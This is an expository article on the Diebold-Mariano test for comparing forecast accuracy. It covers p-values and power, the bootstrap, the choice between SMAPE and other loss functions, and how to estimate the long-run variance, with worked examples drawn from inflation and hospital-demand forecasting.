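# The Diebold-Mariano test on bootstrap samples, and what claims of equal forecast accuracy can show

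## What the test compares, and the statistics needed to read it

The Diebold-Mariano (DM) test compares the accuracy of two sets of forecasts of the same quantity, such as inflation, electricity prices or the number of patients arriving at a hospital. It helps judge whether a difference in accuracy is real or due to chance. Diebold, one of the test's two inventors, introduces it in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2012) with an example about US inflation. The example compares forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with forecasts derived from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose that over some sample of periods the survey forecasts have a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bond forecasts 1.92.

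The survey is ahead, but even if the two forecasts were equally accurate over an endless run of periods, their averages over a finite run would almost never be the same. The ranking alone is therefore weak evidence about which forecast to trust next year. We need to compare the gap of 0.12 with the gaps that chance produces between equally accurate forecasts.

### Errors, losses and the null hypothesis

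A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$, where $y_t$ is the outcome in period $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast. Some forecasters subtract the outcome from the forecast instead. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, does this so that a forecast that is too high has a positive error. Squaring removes the sign, so the choice doesn't affect mean squared error, but it needs checking when a shortfall is worse than a surplus.

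A loss function turns a forecast and an outcome into a cost. Under squared error, a forecast of 5% inflation followed by an outcome of 3% has a loss of 4. The loss differential is the loss of forecast 1 minus the loss of forecast 2 in the same period:

$$d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t})$$

The loss differential is negative in periods when forecast 1 did better. Its average over the sample equals the difference between the two mean losses, which in the inflation example is 1.80 − 1.92 = −0.12. It combines the two series of forecasts and the series of outcomes into a single series, and the DM test concerns the mean of that series.

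The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test puts at risk, is

$$E(d_t) = 0$$

Here $E$ is the expected value, the average over everything that could have happened, not only what did. Forecasters call this condition "equal predictive accuracy", but it is weaker than the name suggests, because two forecasts can satisfy it while disagreeing every day. For example, suppose a hospital receives exactly 100 patients a day, and one forecast is always 110 while another is always 90. Both have a squared error of 100 every day, so the loss differential is always zero, yet staffing to the first forecast leaves nurses idle and staffing to the second leaves patients waiting.

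Differences can also cancel over time. If forecast 1 has the lower loss by 2 units on each of five weekdays, and forecast 2 has the lower loss by 5 units on each of two weekend days, the mean loss differential over the week is zero. A manager who knew this would use forecast 1 on weekdays and forecast 2 on weekends. Diebold raises the same possibility for the business cycle, and suggests looking for it by relating the loss differential to other variables, such as a recession indicator, not just examining its overall mean.

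### A test for forecasts of any origin

Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed the test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, a discussion paper issued that September by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The test works with many kinds of loss, including those that treat over-prediction and under-prediction differently. The errors need not follow a normal distribution or average zero, and they may be correlated over time. The errors of the two forecasts may also be correlated with each other, as one would expect when the same events surprise both forecasters.

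*Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, rejected the paper after a long delay. In a quarter-page report, the referee expressed bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published the paper as *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995). That version added exact tests for small samples, and the bibliographic service EconPapers counted 5,455 citations of it by June 2026.

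The test starts from the forecast errors and requires no knowledge of how the forecasts were produced. It was designed this way because forecasts often come from surveys, market prices, expert judgment or a company's proprietary model, and an outsider cannot write down the model and analyse it in any of these cases. The test's assumptions concern only the loss differential. Roughly, its mean, variance and correlation over time have to stay stable.

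Most later users have wanted the test to tell them which of two models is better. Diebold objects to this use, though he admits that some speculation in the 1995 paper's closing remarks encouraged it. A DM test compares two particular lists of forecasts, which the models produced with particular training data and settings. Retraining either model on other years will produce a different list, and the old test result is at best indirect evidence about that list.

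### p-values, intervals and power

The DM statistic is the mean loss differential divided by an estimate of its standard error. The standard error measures how far a sample mean typically lies from the long-run mean, and its estimate must account for any correlation between loss differentials in neighbouring periods. If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

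Diebold gives no standard error for the inflation example, so the two in this table are invented. They show how much the test's result depends on the standard error when the observed gap stays at −0.12.

| Assumed standard error | DM statistic | p-value | 95% confidence interval | Power if the true difference is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −3.0 | 0.003 | −0.20 to −0.04 | over 99% |
| 0.10 | −1.2 | 0.23 | −0.32 to 0.08 | 52% |

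The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one, calculated as if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation also assumes everything else in the statistical model is true. A small p-value may therefore result from unequal forecast accuracy or from a bad standard error. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation already assumes that it is.

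These p-values count deviations in both directions. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, instead recommends a separate one-sided test in each direction, which it considers more informative.

The significance level is a cut-off for the p-value, usually 0.05, which the researcher fixes before seeing the data. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below this level. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, describe the level as the maximum long-run proportion of false rejections over repeated samples, which does not apply to any single result. A test's size is the proportion of true null hypotheses it actually rejects. If a test at the 5% level rejects 10% of true null hypotheses, its size is 10%, and its significant results are less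 trustworthy than the level suggests. The DM test can over-reject in this way because the normal distribution is only an approximation in finite samples.

A 95% confidence interval contains every value of the expected loss differential that a test at the 5% level would not reject. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals computed this way over many samples will contain the true value. The interval is usually the most useful of these numbers for a reader of forecast comparisons, because it is in the units of the loss and shows how large a difference is consistent with the data.

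Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists. With a standard error of 0.10, a true difference of 0.20 leads to rejection only about half the time. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, which counts a rejection towards power only if it favours the better forecast, and calls a rejection in favour of the worse one a "type III error".

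The difference used in a power calculation has to come from outside the data, for example from what would matter to the person using the forecasts. As Greenland and colleagues point out, power calculated at the observed difference adds nothing, because it is only the p-value in another form.

### Why a non-rejection is not evidence of equality

With the larger standard error, the inflation example ends in a non-rejection, a result that is not statistically significant. The confidence interval still extends down to −0.32, an advantage for the survey of about a sixth of the bond forecasts' mean squared error, so the non-rejection does not establish that the survey and bond forecasts are equally accurate.

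One can also test values other than zero for the expected loss differential. The observed value, −0.12, fits the data best. The hypothesis that the differential is −0.24 has a p-value of 0.23, the same as the hypothesis of no difference, because −0.12 lies halfway between −0.24 and zero. By this measure, the data are as compatible with a survey advantage twice the observed size as with no advantage.

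Failing to reject equal accuracy does not show that the difference is small, even when the test has high power. A test with a standard error of 0.10 has 90% power against a true difference of 0.324. Suppose such a test yields a mean loss differential of −0.18. The p-value for no difference is 0.07, so the test does not reject equality. But the p-value for a differential of −0.324 is 0.15, so the data fit that large difference better than they fit equality. Greenland and colleagues list among their 25 common misinterpretations the argument that a test this powerful would have detected the large difference if there were one. Showing that a difference is small requires a test designed for that purpose, with the largest difference that counts as small set in advance.

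Even experienced researchers treat non-significant results as showing no effect in published work. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles published in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021, all of which discussed a non-significant finding of their own. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles made this mistake. Their coding was strict, since it counted soft wording such as "similar" and, where an article had several relevant statements, used the most revealing one, which was often a mistaken one. Even so, they estimate that 54% to 62% explicitly claimed there was no effect in the whole population. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it.

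The way a result is presented seems to make some difference to how people read it. In research on Australian university students, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it with confidence intervals. This research is included in a review by Lytsy and colleagues of 55 studies on how people interpret statistics.

### The bootstrap, with five numbers

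The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample when only one sample is available. A bootstrap sample is a data set of the original length, drawn at random with replacement from the observed data. For example, suppose five daily loss differentials are 3, −1, 2, −2 and 4, with a mean of 1.2. Drawing one of these numbers at random five times, and putting it back after each draw, might give 4, 2, 4, −1 and 3. The 4 appears twice, the −2 is missing, and the mean is 2.4. Another five draws might give −2, 3, −1, −2 and 2, with a mean of 0.

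A computer repeats this thousands of times and records the mean each time. The standard deviation of the recorded means is the bootstrap standard error, and the range of their middle 95% is a simple confidence interval. With five numbers there are only 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws, so the bootstrap standard error can be calculated exactly. It is 1.04, about a tenth too small compared with the 1.16 from the usual textbook formula. Hesterberg (2014) warns in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that simple bootstrap intervals are too short in small samples. With a year of daily data, this particular shortfall almost vanishes.

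The bootstrap means cluster around the observed mean of 1.2, not around zero. Hesterberg illustrates this with a student's record of television commercials, which took up 2.34 minutes more per half hour on basic cable channels than on extended ones. Shuffling the channel labels at random, as if the two groups did not differ, produced differences centred on zero. Bootstrap samples from each group produced differences centred on 2.34. Calculating a p-value requires the distribution of the statistic under the null hypothesis, which ordinary bootstrap samples do not provide. They vary around the difference in the original data, and drawing more of them adds no new days of evidence.

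### The claim and the decisions that rest on it

Researchers who compare forecasting methods often want to report a tie, and they word it in different ways. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, a study of stock index forecasts, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) warn that poor evaluation can make a forecast look 30% to 40% better than simply predicting that tomorrow's close will equal today's, when the two are "statistically indistinguishable". That phrase describes a test result on a given sample, so it is a weaker claim than "these two models have equal predictive accuracy", which is about the models themselves.

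In *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim about two models when most DM tests on bootstrap samples find no significant difference between them. Based on this claim, they leave weather forecasts out of the model's inputs and look for the simplest model that either has the lowest error or ties with the one that does.

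## Choosing the loss function: SMAPE and its alternatives

Crisafulli and colleagues used SMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, as the loss function in their DM tests. Their claim that two models have equal predictive accuracy is therefore only about expected SMAPE, and the result may differ under another loss function. Suppose one forecast misses by 10 patients every day, while another is right on nine days out of ten and misses by 100 on the tenth. Both have a mean absolute error of 10, but their mean squared errors are 100 and 1,000, respectively.

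### The formulas, and which of them the test can use

The DM test needs a loss for each period, not just a score for the whole sample. Most common accuracy measures are averages of such losses. In this table, $Q$ is a constant explained below.

| Measure | Loss in period $t$ | Can the DM test use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | $(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2$ | Yes |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | None; it is $\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$ | Only through squared errors |
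| Mean absolute error (MAE) | $\lvert y_t-\hat{y}_t\rvert$ | Yes |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | $100\,\lvert y_t-\hat{y}_t\rvert / y_t$ | Yes, if every outcome is above zero |
| SMAPE, for non-negative data | $200\,\lvert y_t-\hat{y}_t\rvert / (y_t+\hat{y}_t)$ | Yes, unless outcome and forecast are both zero |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | $\lvert y_t-\hat{y}_t\rvert / Q$ | Yes, with the same result as absolute error |

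RMSE is the exception because the root is taken after averaging. Taking the root of each squared error would give the absolute error, which is a different loss. But two forecasts have the same RMSE exactly when they have the same MSE, so a researcher can compare RMSEs by running the test on squared errors. The mean loss differential is then in squared units. For RMSEs of 11.33 and 11.67 patients, it is about 7.8, although the RMSEs differ by 0.34.

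*Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recommends a measure for calibrating a model on many series, and a similar step works for it. The measure is the geometric mean of the ratios of each absolute error to that of a random walk, which forecasts no change from the last value. Taking logarithms turns the geometric mean into an ordinary average. The random walk's error is the same for both forecasts and cancels, so the DM test can use the logarithm of the absolute error, provided neither forecast is ever exactly right.

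Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE. Its scaling constant is the average absolute change from one period to the next in the data used to fit the model:

$$Q = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \lvert y_t - y_{t-1}\rvert$$

where $T$ is the number of those earlier periods. A MASE of 0.8 means that the forecast's errors are on average 80% as large as those from repeating the previous value over the fitting period. For a single series, dividing every loss by $Q$ shrinks the mean loss differential and its standard error in the same proportion, and the DM statistic doesn't change. The scaling matters only when a researcher averages over several series of different sizes.

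### One name, several definitions

In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman traces how SMAPE acquired its competing formulas. Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" in 1985, with $y_t+\hat{y}_t$ in the denominator. Flores halved the measure in 1986. Makridakis called almost the same measure "symmetric" in 1993, using the absolute value of the sum, $\lvert y_t+\hat{y}_t\rvert$. In a 2004 working paper, Chen and Yang used the sum of the absolute values, $\lvert y_t\rvert+\lvert\hat{y}_t\rvert$, and dropped the multiplier of 100.

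For non-negative data these definitions differ only by a constant factor, but they diverge when a forecast is negative. With an outcome of 10 and a forecast of −15, Armstrong's formula gives −1000%, Makridakis's gives 1000%, and Chen and Yang's gives 200% once the multiplier is restored. The M3 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods with results published in 2000, used SMAPE. Its data were positive, but some of the forecasts were negative, and Hyndman could not reproduce the published scores with any of the definitions.

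The confusion over SMAPE's definition persists. The *SMAPE* documentation page for the permetrics software library lists four variants and credits Armstrong with a denominator of absolute values, but according to Hyndman, Armstrong did not use absolute values. Crisafulli and colleagues use Makridakis's version, which ranges from 0 to 200 for patient counts. A SMAPE of 10.81 in their tables would be about 5.4 in Flores's version. This factor of two doesn't affect the DM statistic, but a reader who compares SMAPEs across studies has to check which version each study uses.

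### SMAPE with numbers

If 100 patients arrive and the forecast was 150, the SMAPE loss is 200 × 50 / 250 = 40%. If the forecast was 50, the loss is 200 × 50 / 150 = 66.7%. Both forecasts are off by 50 patients, and MAPE would be 50% for each, but SMAPE penalizes the under-forecast more. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) made this criticism in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*.

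SMAPE is called symmetric because swapping the forecast and the outcome leaves the error unchanged. The error is 40% whether the forecast is 100 and the outcome 150 or the reverse, whereas MAPE gives 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. SMAPE depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome and is the same for a ratio and its inverse, so forecasting half the outcome gives the same error as forecasting double.

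In the Mallorca study, a neural network without tourist data had a SMAPE of 65.67 and a mean absolute error of 105 patients for the low-risk group, aged 15 to 54. Dividing the mean absolute error of the study's best random forest by its SMAPE suggests that about 210 such patients arrived on a typical day. The network's two scores are consistent with it forecasting only about half that number. Forecasting 105 patients too many would have given the same mean absolute error but a SMAPE of about 40.

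Crisafulli and colleagues chose SMAPE because it "avoids issues of dividing by zero", which they thought could arise on a quiet night shift or among high-risk patients. When the outcome is 0, SMAPE avoids this problem only if the forecast is positive. Any positive forecast $\hat{y}$ then has a loss of $200\hat{y}/\hat{y}$, or 200%, so forecasts of 1 patient and 60 patients are penalized equally. If the forecast is also 0, the formula gives 0/0, so a perfect forecast has no score unless the software assigns one.

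In a DM test, a day with no patients therefore adds a loss differential of 200 − 200 = 0 whenever both forecasts are positive. The day counts towards the sample size but cannot favour either forecast, however much they differ. It also adds 0.55 points to each model's SMAPE over a 365-day year. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* offers one way to keep the information lost on such days.

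 That 2021 paper charges $\hat{y}/(1+\hat{y})$ when the outcome is zero, so a forecast of 1 costs 0.5 and a forecast of 60 costs 0.98.

None of this is likely to have affected the Mallorca results. The same division as before gives about 50 high-risk patients at the hospital on a typical day, and more on a typical night shift. A count of zero would have been very unlikely, so MAPE would have worked too.

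### The best forecast under each loss

The best forecast of an uncertain outcome depends on the loss function. For example, a small clinic on a tourist route might receive 1, 2, 3, 20 or 24 patients a day with equal probability, depending on whether a coach stops nearby. Nobody can tell in advance which it will be, so the forecast is the same every day. This table gives the expected loss of four forecasts, with the lowest value for each loss function in bold.

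| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 9.0 | **61.5** | 106.3 |
| 2 | 162 | 8.4 | 63.0 | **87.9** |
| 3 | 147 | **8.2** | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| 10 | **98** | 9.6 | 328.3 | 110.7 |

Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, which is 10. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 3, because raising the forecast by one patient adds one to the error on days with fewer patients than forecast and removes one on days with more. The median is also the best forecast under MASE.

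MAPE divides each error by the outcome, so errors on small outcomes count for more. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that the best forecast under MAPE is the median after weighting each outcome's probability by $1/y$. At the clinic these weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.05 and 0.04. The first weight is more than half of the total, so the best forecast is 1. *Error measures* gives the example of a fair die, where forecasting the average roll of 3.5 has an expected MAPE of 71%, and forecasting 2 lowers it to 52%.

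The best forecast under SMAPE is in general neither the mean nor the median. To find it, one only has to try the possible outcomes, because the expected SMAPE never has a low point between two neighbouring ones. At the clinic, forecasts of 20 and 24 have expected SMAPEs of 102.1 and 105.4, both higher than that of 2, so 2 is the best. One fault that Kolassa (2026) lists in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* is that the best forecast for counts is always a whole number, and is zero if zeros are common enough.

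SMAPE leads to such a low forecast even though, as Goodwin and Lawton showed, it penalises low forecasts more when the outcome is fixed. A forecaster has to choose one forecast for many possible outcomes, and SMAPE then penalises over-forecasts more. For a forecast of 100, it is 66.7% if the outcome is 50 but only 40% if the outcome is 150. When outcomes stay within 10% or 20% of the forecast, the two effects nearly cancel and the best forecast is close to the median, but the clinic's outcomes are much further apart.

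The choice of loss can therefore decide which forecast wins a DM test. With enough days of data from the clinic, a test on squared error would find that "always 10" beats "always 2", a test on SMAPE would find the reverse, and each result would be correct for the loss used.

Gneiting demonstrates the problem with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knows how the prices are generated forecasts the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the lowest absolute percentage error by a wide margin. The optimist does best on a fourth loss, which divides the error by the forecast.

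The statistician lost because nobody had said which loss would be used to score the forecasts. Knowing that, the statistician could have forecast the median for the absolute error and lowered the score to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either disclose the loss in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and then use a loss for which that quantity is the best forecast.

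Crisafulli and colleagues trained their neural networks to minimise squared error but judged them by SMAPE. This mismatch probably made little difference for the better models, whose typical errors were around 10%, but it could matter a great deal for a small hospital with a few patients per shift.

MASE would not solve the problem there. Hyndman and Koehler recommend it because it stays defined when the data contain zeros, and it was the only measure they compared that did so for their three example series. But if patients arrive at random at an average of 0.6 per shift, 55% of shifts have none, so the median is zero and a forecast of zero for every shift has the lowest expected MASE. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is still the mean, 0.6.

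### The case for SMAPE

SMAPE has two advantages. It has no units, so a hospital can read its accuracy for 50 high-risk patients and 210 low-risk patients on the same scale. It also cannot exceed 200 for non-negative data, which keeps one day's large error from dominating the average and guarantees the finite variance that a DM test requires of the loss differential. MAPE does not guarantee this. In Gneiting's simulation, where prices were often close to zero, the statistician's forecasts had a mean absolute percentage error of about 258,000, expressed as a fraction rather than a percentage.

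*How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, by Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, argues for the SMAPE formula itself. It treats the forecast and the measured outcome as two approximations of an unknown true value, and looks for the smallest percentage error that could account for both. For 100 and 150 this is 20%, since both lie within 20% of 125. SMAPE is twice that, or 40%. The derivation is sound, but it suits two noisy measurements better than a forecast and a count of patients, because the count is close to exact.

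The same paper wrongly claims that the best single forecast for two equally likely values is their geometric mean. For values of 1 and 4, forecasting the geometric mean, 2, gives an expected SMAPE of 66.7, while forecasting either 1 or 4 gives 60. The paper solves for the point where the slope of the expected SMAPE is zero, but that point is a local maximum.

Familiarity is another argument for SMAPE, since many researchers know it from the M3 competition. The survey *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures* prefers SMAPE and mean squared error for reporting the results of a single method. Hyndman finds the competition argument less convincing, because the M3 forecasts are publicly available and anyone can score them again with another measure.

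Some researchers doubt that the choice matters much. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which different measures produced only small discrepancies in the average ranking of methods. This is reassuring for someone choosing a method for thousands of series, but less so for someone running a DM test between two close competitors on one series, where the difference in accuracy may also be small.

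Kolassa calls SMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous". When outcomes are far from zero and errors are small, it does little harm but adds little, because it almost equals the absolute difference between the logarithms of forecast and outcome. For a forecast 10% too high, SMAPE is 9.52% and the log difference, multiplied by 100, is 9.53. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, proposes using the difference in logarithms directly, because MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. The danger arises when outcomes are near zero, where SMAPE can favour useless forecasts.

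### A ranking that depends on the loss

The Mallorca tables contain a reversal of this kind between two random forests, which are models that average the predictions of many decision trees. It occurs in the medium-risk group, patients aged 55 to 74.

| Random forest | SMAPE | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tourist data | 10.96 | 9.07 | **11.33** |
| Without weather or tourist data | **10.81** | **9.03** | 11.67 |

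The model without weather data is slightly ahead on SMAPE and absolute error, and behind on RMSE. Its absolute errors must vary more from day to day. It is a little closer on average, but its bad days are worse, and squaring gives those days more weight. A hospital that copes easily with being 9 patients out but not with being 25 out might therefore prefer to keep the weather forecasts. (The study's text describes the first model as lacking tourist numbers only, while a table caption has it lacking resident numbers as well, so the exact difference between the two models is uncertain.)

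The gaps are small, and the reversal could easily be chance. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 across bootstrap samples, which suggests caution, though it does not measure the uncertainty in the gap between two models. Both models are scored on the same days, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Still, if the study had used RMSE to choose its model, it would have started from a different ranking, and the DM tests would have used different loss differentials.

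### Starting from the decision

The loss function should depend on how the hospital will use the forecast. If it is ordering supplies that keep, such as dressings, it needs to know the total over many days. That total is the number of days times the mean, so squared error is a sensible choice.

If the level of the series changes a lot, squared error gives the busy season most of the weight. A loss called QLIKE avoids this and still has the mean as its best forecast:

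$$L(y_t,\hat{y}_t) = \frac{y_t}{\hat{y}_t} - \ln\frac{y_t}{\hat{y}_t} - 1$$

Like SMAPE, this loss depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. The logarithm is undefined when the outcome is zero, but the $\ln y_t$ term is the same for both forecasts, so it cancels algebraically in the loss differential. The differential stays finite as long as both forecasts are positive.

In staffing, a shortage of nurses usually does more harm than a surplus. Suppose the loss for each patient above the forecast is three times the loss for each patient below it. The best forecast is then the 75% quantile, the level that demand stays at or below on three days out of four. At the clinic with the coaches, this is 20 patients. The expected loss is 13.2 for a forecast of 20, 19.2 for the mean of 10, and 24.8 for the forecast of 2 that minimizes expected SMAPE. The DM test can use this loss because it can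 be calculated for each day.

*Error measures* points out that if two forecasts lead to the same production plan, they are equally good for that purpose, whatever their errors. For example, if a hospital adds a nurse for every ten expected patients, forecasts of 81 and 88 may produce the same roster. The chapter suggests simulating the process that turns forecasts into decisions. A hospital that can work out what each day would have cost under each forecast's roster can run the DM test on the daily differences in cost. It should decide to use cost as the loss before comparing the models, because with half a dozen losses available, it is easy to find one that gives the preferred answer.

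## Computing the Diebold-Mariano statistic

Once a researcher has chosen the loss function, the DM statistic takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the standard error, because the same loss differentials can be significant with one estimator and not with another.

In the inflation example, suppose the survey and bond forecasts are both made two quarters ahead ($h=2$) and cover 40 quarters ($T=40$). The mean loss differential $\bar d$ is still −0.12, in favour of the survey.

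### The calculation

The standard error depends on how much the loss differentials vary, and on whether neighbouring ones tend to be high or low together. Autocovariances measure both:

$$\hat\gamma_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=j+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d)$$

For $j=0$, the autocovariance is the variance of the loss differentials, which we take to be 0.36. For $j=1$, it is the covariance between each quarter's loss differential and the previous quarter's, which we take to be 0.09. The correlation is therefore 0.25.

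The long-run variance combines them:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j=0.36+2\times 0.09=0.54$$

The covariance is multiplied by 2 because the variance of a sum counts each pair's covariance twice. A sum of 40 loss differentials includes 40 individual terms and 39 neighbouring pairs, so its variance is 40 × 0.36 + 2 × 39 × 0.09 = 21.42. Dividing by 40² gives 0.0134 for the variance of the mean, very close to 0.54/40 = 0.0135.

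The DM statistic is the mean divided by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}}=\frac{-0.12}{\sqrt{0.54/40}}=\frac{-0.12}{0.116}=-1.03$$

Under the standard normal distribution, this statistic has a two-sided p-value of 0.30, so the test does not reject equal accuracy. Ignoring the correlation would have given a standard error of 0.095 and a statistic of −1.26. Because the correlation is positive, each quarter adds less new information, and these 40 quarters provide only about as much information as 27 independent ones.

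Diebold points out that the DM test amounts to regressing $d_t$ on a constant alone. The estimated constant is $\bar d$, and its t-ratio is the DM statistic, provided the standard errors allow for autocorrelation. In the example, ordinary standard errors would give −1.25. The common Newey-West standard errors with one lag would give −1.13, because they halve the weight on the first autocovariance.

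### Why $h$-step forecasts suggest $h-1$ autocovariances

Suppose a forecaster predicts fourth-quarter inflation at the end of the second quarter. Surprises in the third and fourth quarters contribute to the error. The next forecast is made at the end of the third quarter for the first quarter of the next year, and surprises in the fourth and first quarters contribute to its error. The two errors share the fourth-quarter surprise, so they are correlated. Errors from forecasts made two quarters apart share no surprises.

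In general, the errors of good $h$-step forecasts are related only if they are less than $h$ periods apart. Diebold and Mariano therefore used only the first $h-1$ autocovariances. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, apply the same reasoning to a model of GDP growth. In that model, two forecast errors are independent if the spans from forecast date to target date do not overlap, and typically dependent if they do.

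This argument assumes that forecasters use all the information they have. If a forecaster repeats the same mistake for a year, the errors will be correlated at longer lags too. Squared errors can also be correlated at longer lags when calm and turbulent periods persist. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, accept that the assumption may fail but consider it reasonable and useful in practice.

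The rule of including $h-1$ autocovariances can fail badly when one of the forecasts is a naive benchmark. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) compared US professional forecasters with a random walk. For forecasts of the current quarter's unemployment rate in 2007–2016, the rule includes no autocovariances and gave a DM statistic of 2.83. However, the loss differentials of neighbouring quarters had a correlation of 0.67, mostly because the random walk repeatedly erred in the same direction. A variance estimate that allowed for this correlation lowered the statistic to 1.81, below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

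The formulas also use deviations from one overall mean, so if the expected loss differential changes over time, that change enters the variance estimate as noise. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the estimated long-run variance then grows without limit as the sample gets longer, and the test's size falls to zero. The test can also lose power against small differences. Anyone who reads non-rejections as ties should therefore plot the loss differentials first.

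### The small-sample correction

Autocovariances tend to come out too low in small samples, because they measure deviations from the sample mean, which is closer to the data than the true mean is. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction that multiplies the DM statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and compares the result with a t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails than the normal. In the example the factor is $\sqrt{37.05/40}=0.962$. The statistic becomes −0.99 and the p-value rises to about 0.33.

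For one-step forecasts the factor is $\sqrt{(T-1)/T}$, and the corrected test is exactly the ordinary paired t-test applied to the two series of losses. The correction is larger at longer horizons. With 40 forecasts made twelve steps ahead, it shrinks the statistic by 29%.

The R function `dm.test` applies this version, according to R Documentation's *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy*. Its default horizon is 1, so a user who forgot to change it in the inflation example would get −1.25 instead of −0.99. The function takes forecast errors and a power, usually 1 for absolute error or 2 for squared error, so it has no setting for SMAPE. To use SMAPE, a user can enter the two series of SMAPE losses in place of the errors and set the power to 1.

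### When the estimated variance is negative

The long-run variance estimated from $h-1$ autocovariances can be negative, even though the true value cannot. If the five daily loss differentials from the bootstrap example (3, −1, 2, −2 and 4) came from two-day-ahead forecasts, the estimate would use their variance, 5.36, and their first autocovariance, −3.45. It would equal 5.36 + 2(−3.45) = −1.54, which has no real square root, so the DM statistic could not be computed.

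Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates of the long-run variance to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that they are common when the horizon is long and the sample short. In their simulations of six-step forecasts without serial correlation, the estimate was negative 42% of the time with 8 forecasts, 22% with 16, 8.5% with 32 and 1.7% with 64. They also copied the set-up of a published study of euro-area inflation, which had 21 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead, and about a third of the estimates were negative.

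*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) may contain a recent example. It compares models of Canadian inflation, including ARIMA, a standard linear time-series model, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The DM statistic comparing these two on 45 forecasts made twelve months ahead was undefined. Agyekum attributes this to a loss differential with almost no variance. A negative variance estimate seems more likely to me, because a tiny positive one would have produced a huge statistic rather than an undefined one.

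ARIMA's root mean squared error was more than three times XGBoost's, and the variance would be near zero only if the gap were nearly the same every month.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse compared several ways to proceed when the variance estimate is negative. This table shows their results at the 10% level for 16 forecasts made six steps ahead. Power is measured when one forecast's mean squared error is seven times the other's, with each test adjusted to have a true size of 10%.

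| Response to a negative estimate | Size, no serial correlation | Size, strong serial correlation | Power, no serial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as zero and reject | 34.0% | 27.7% | Not given |
| Do not reject | 12.3% | 15.6% | 44.1% |
| Use the variance $\hat\gamma_0$ alone | 14.5% | 20.8% | 54.5% |
| Switch to Bartlett weights | 19.6% | 21.8% | 50.6% |
| Use Bartlett weights in every case | 22.7% | 31.2% | 67.7% |
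| Use the periodogram in every case | 9.2% | 11.8% | 63.2% |

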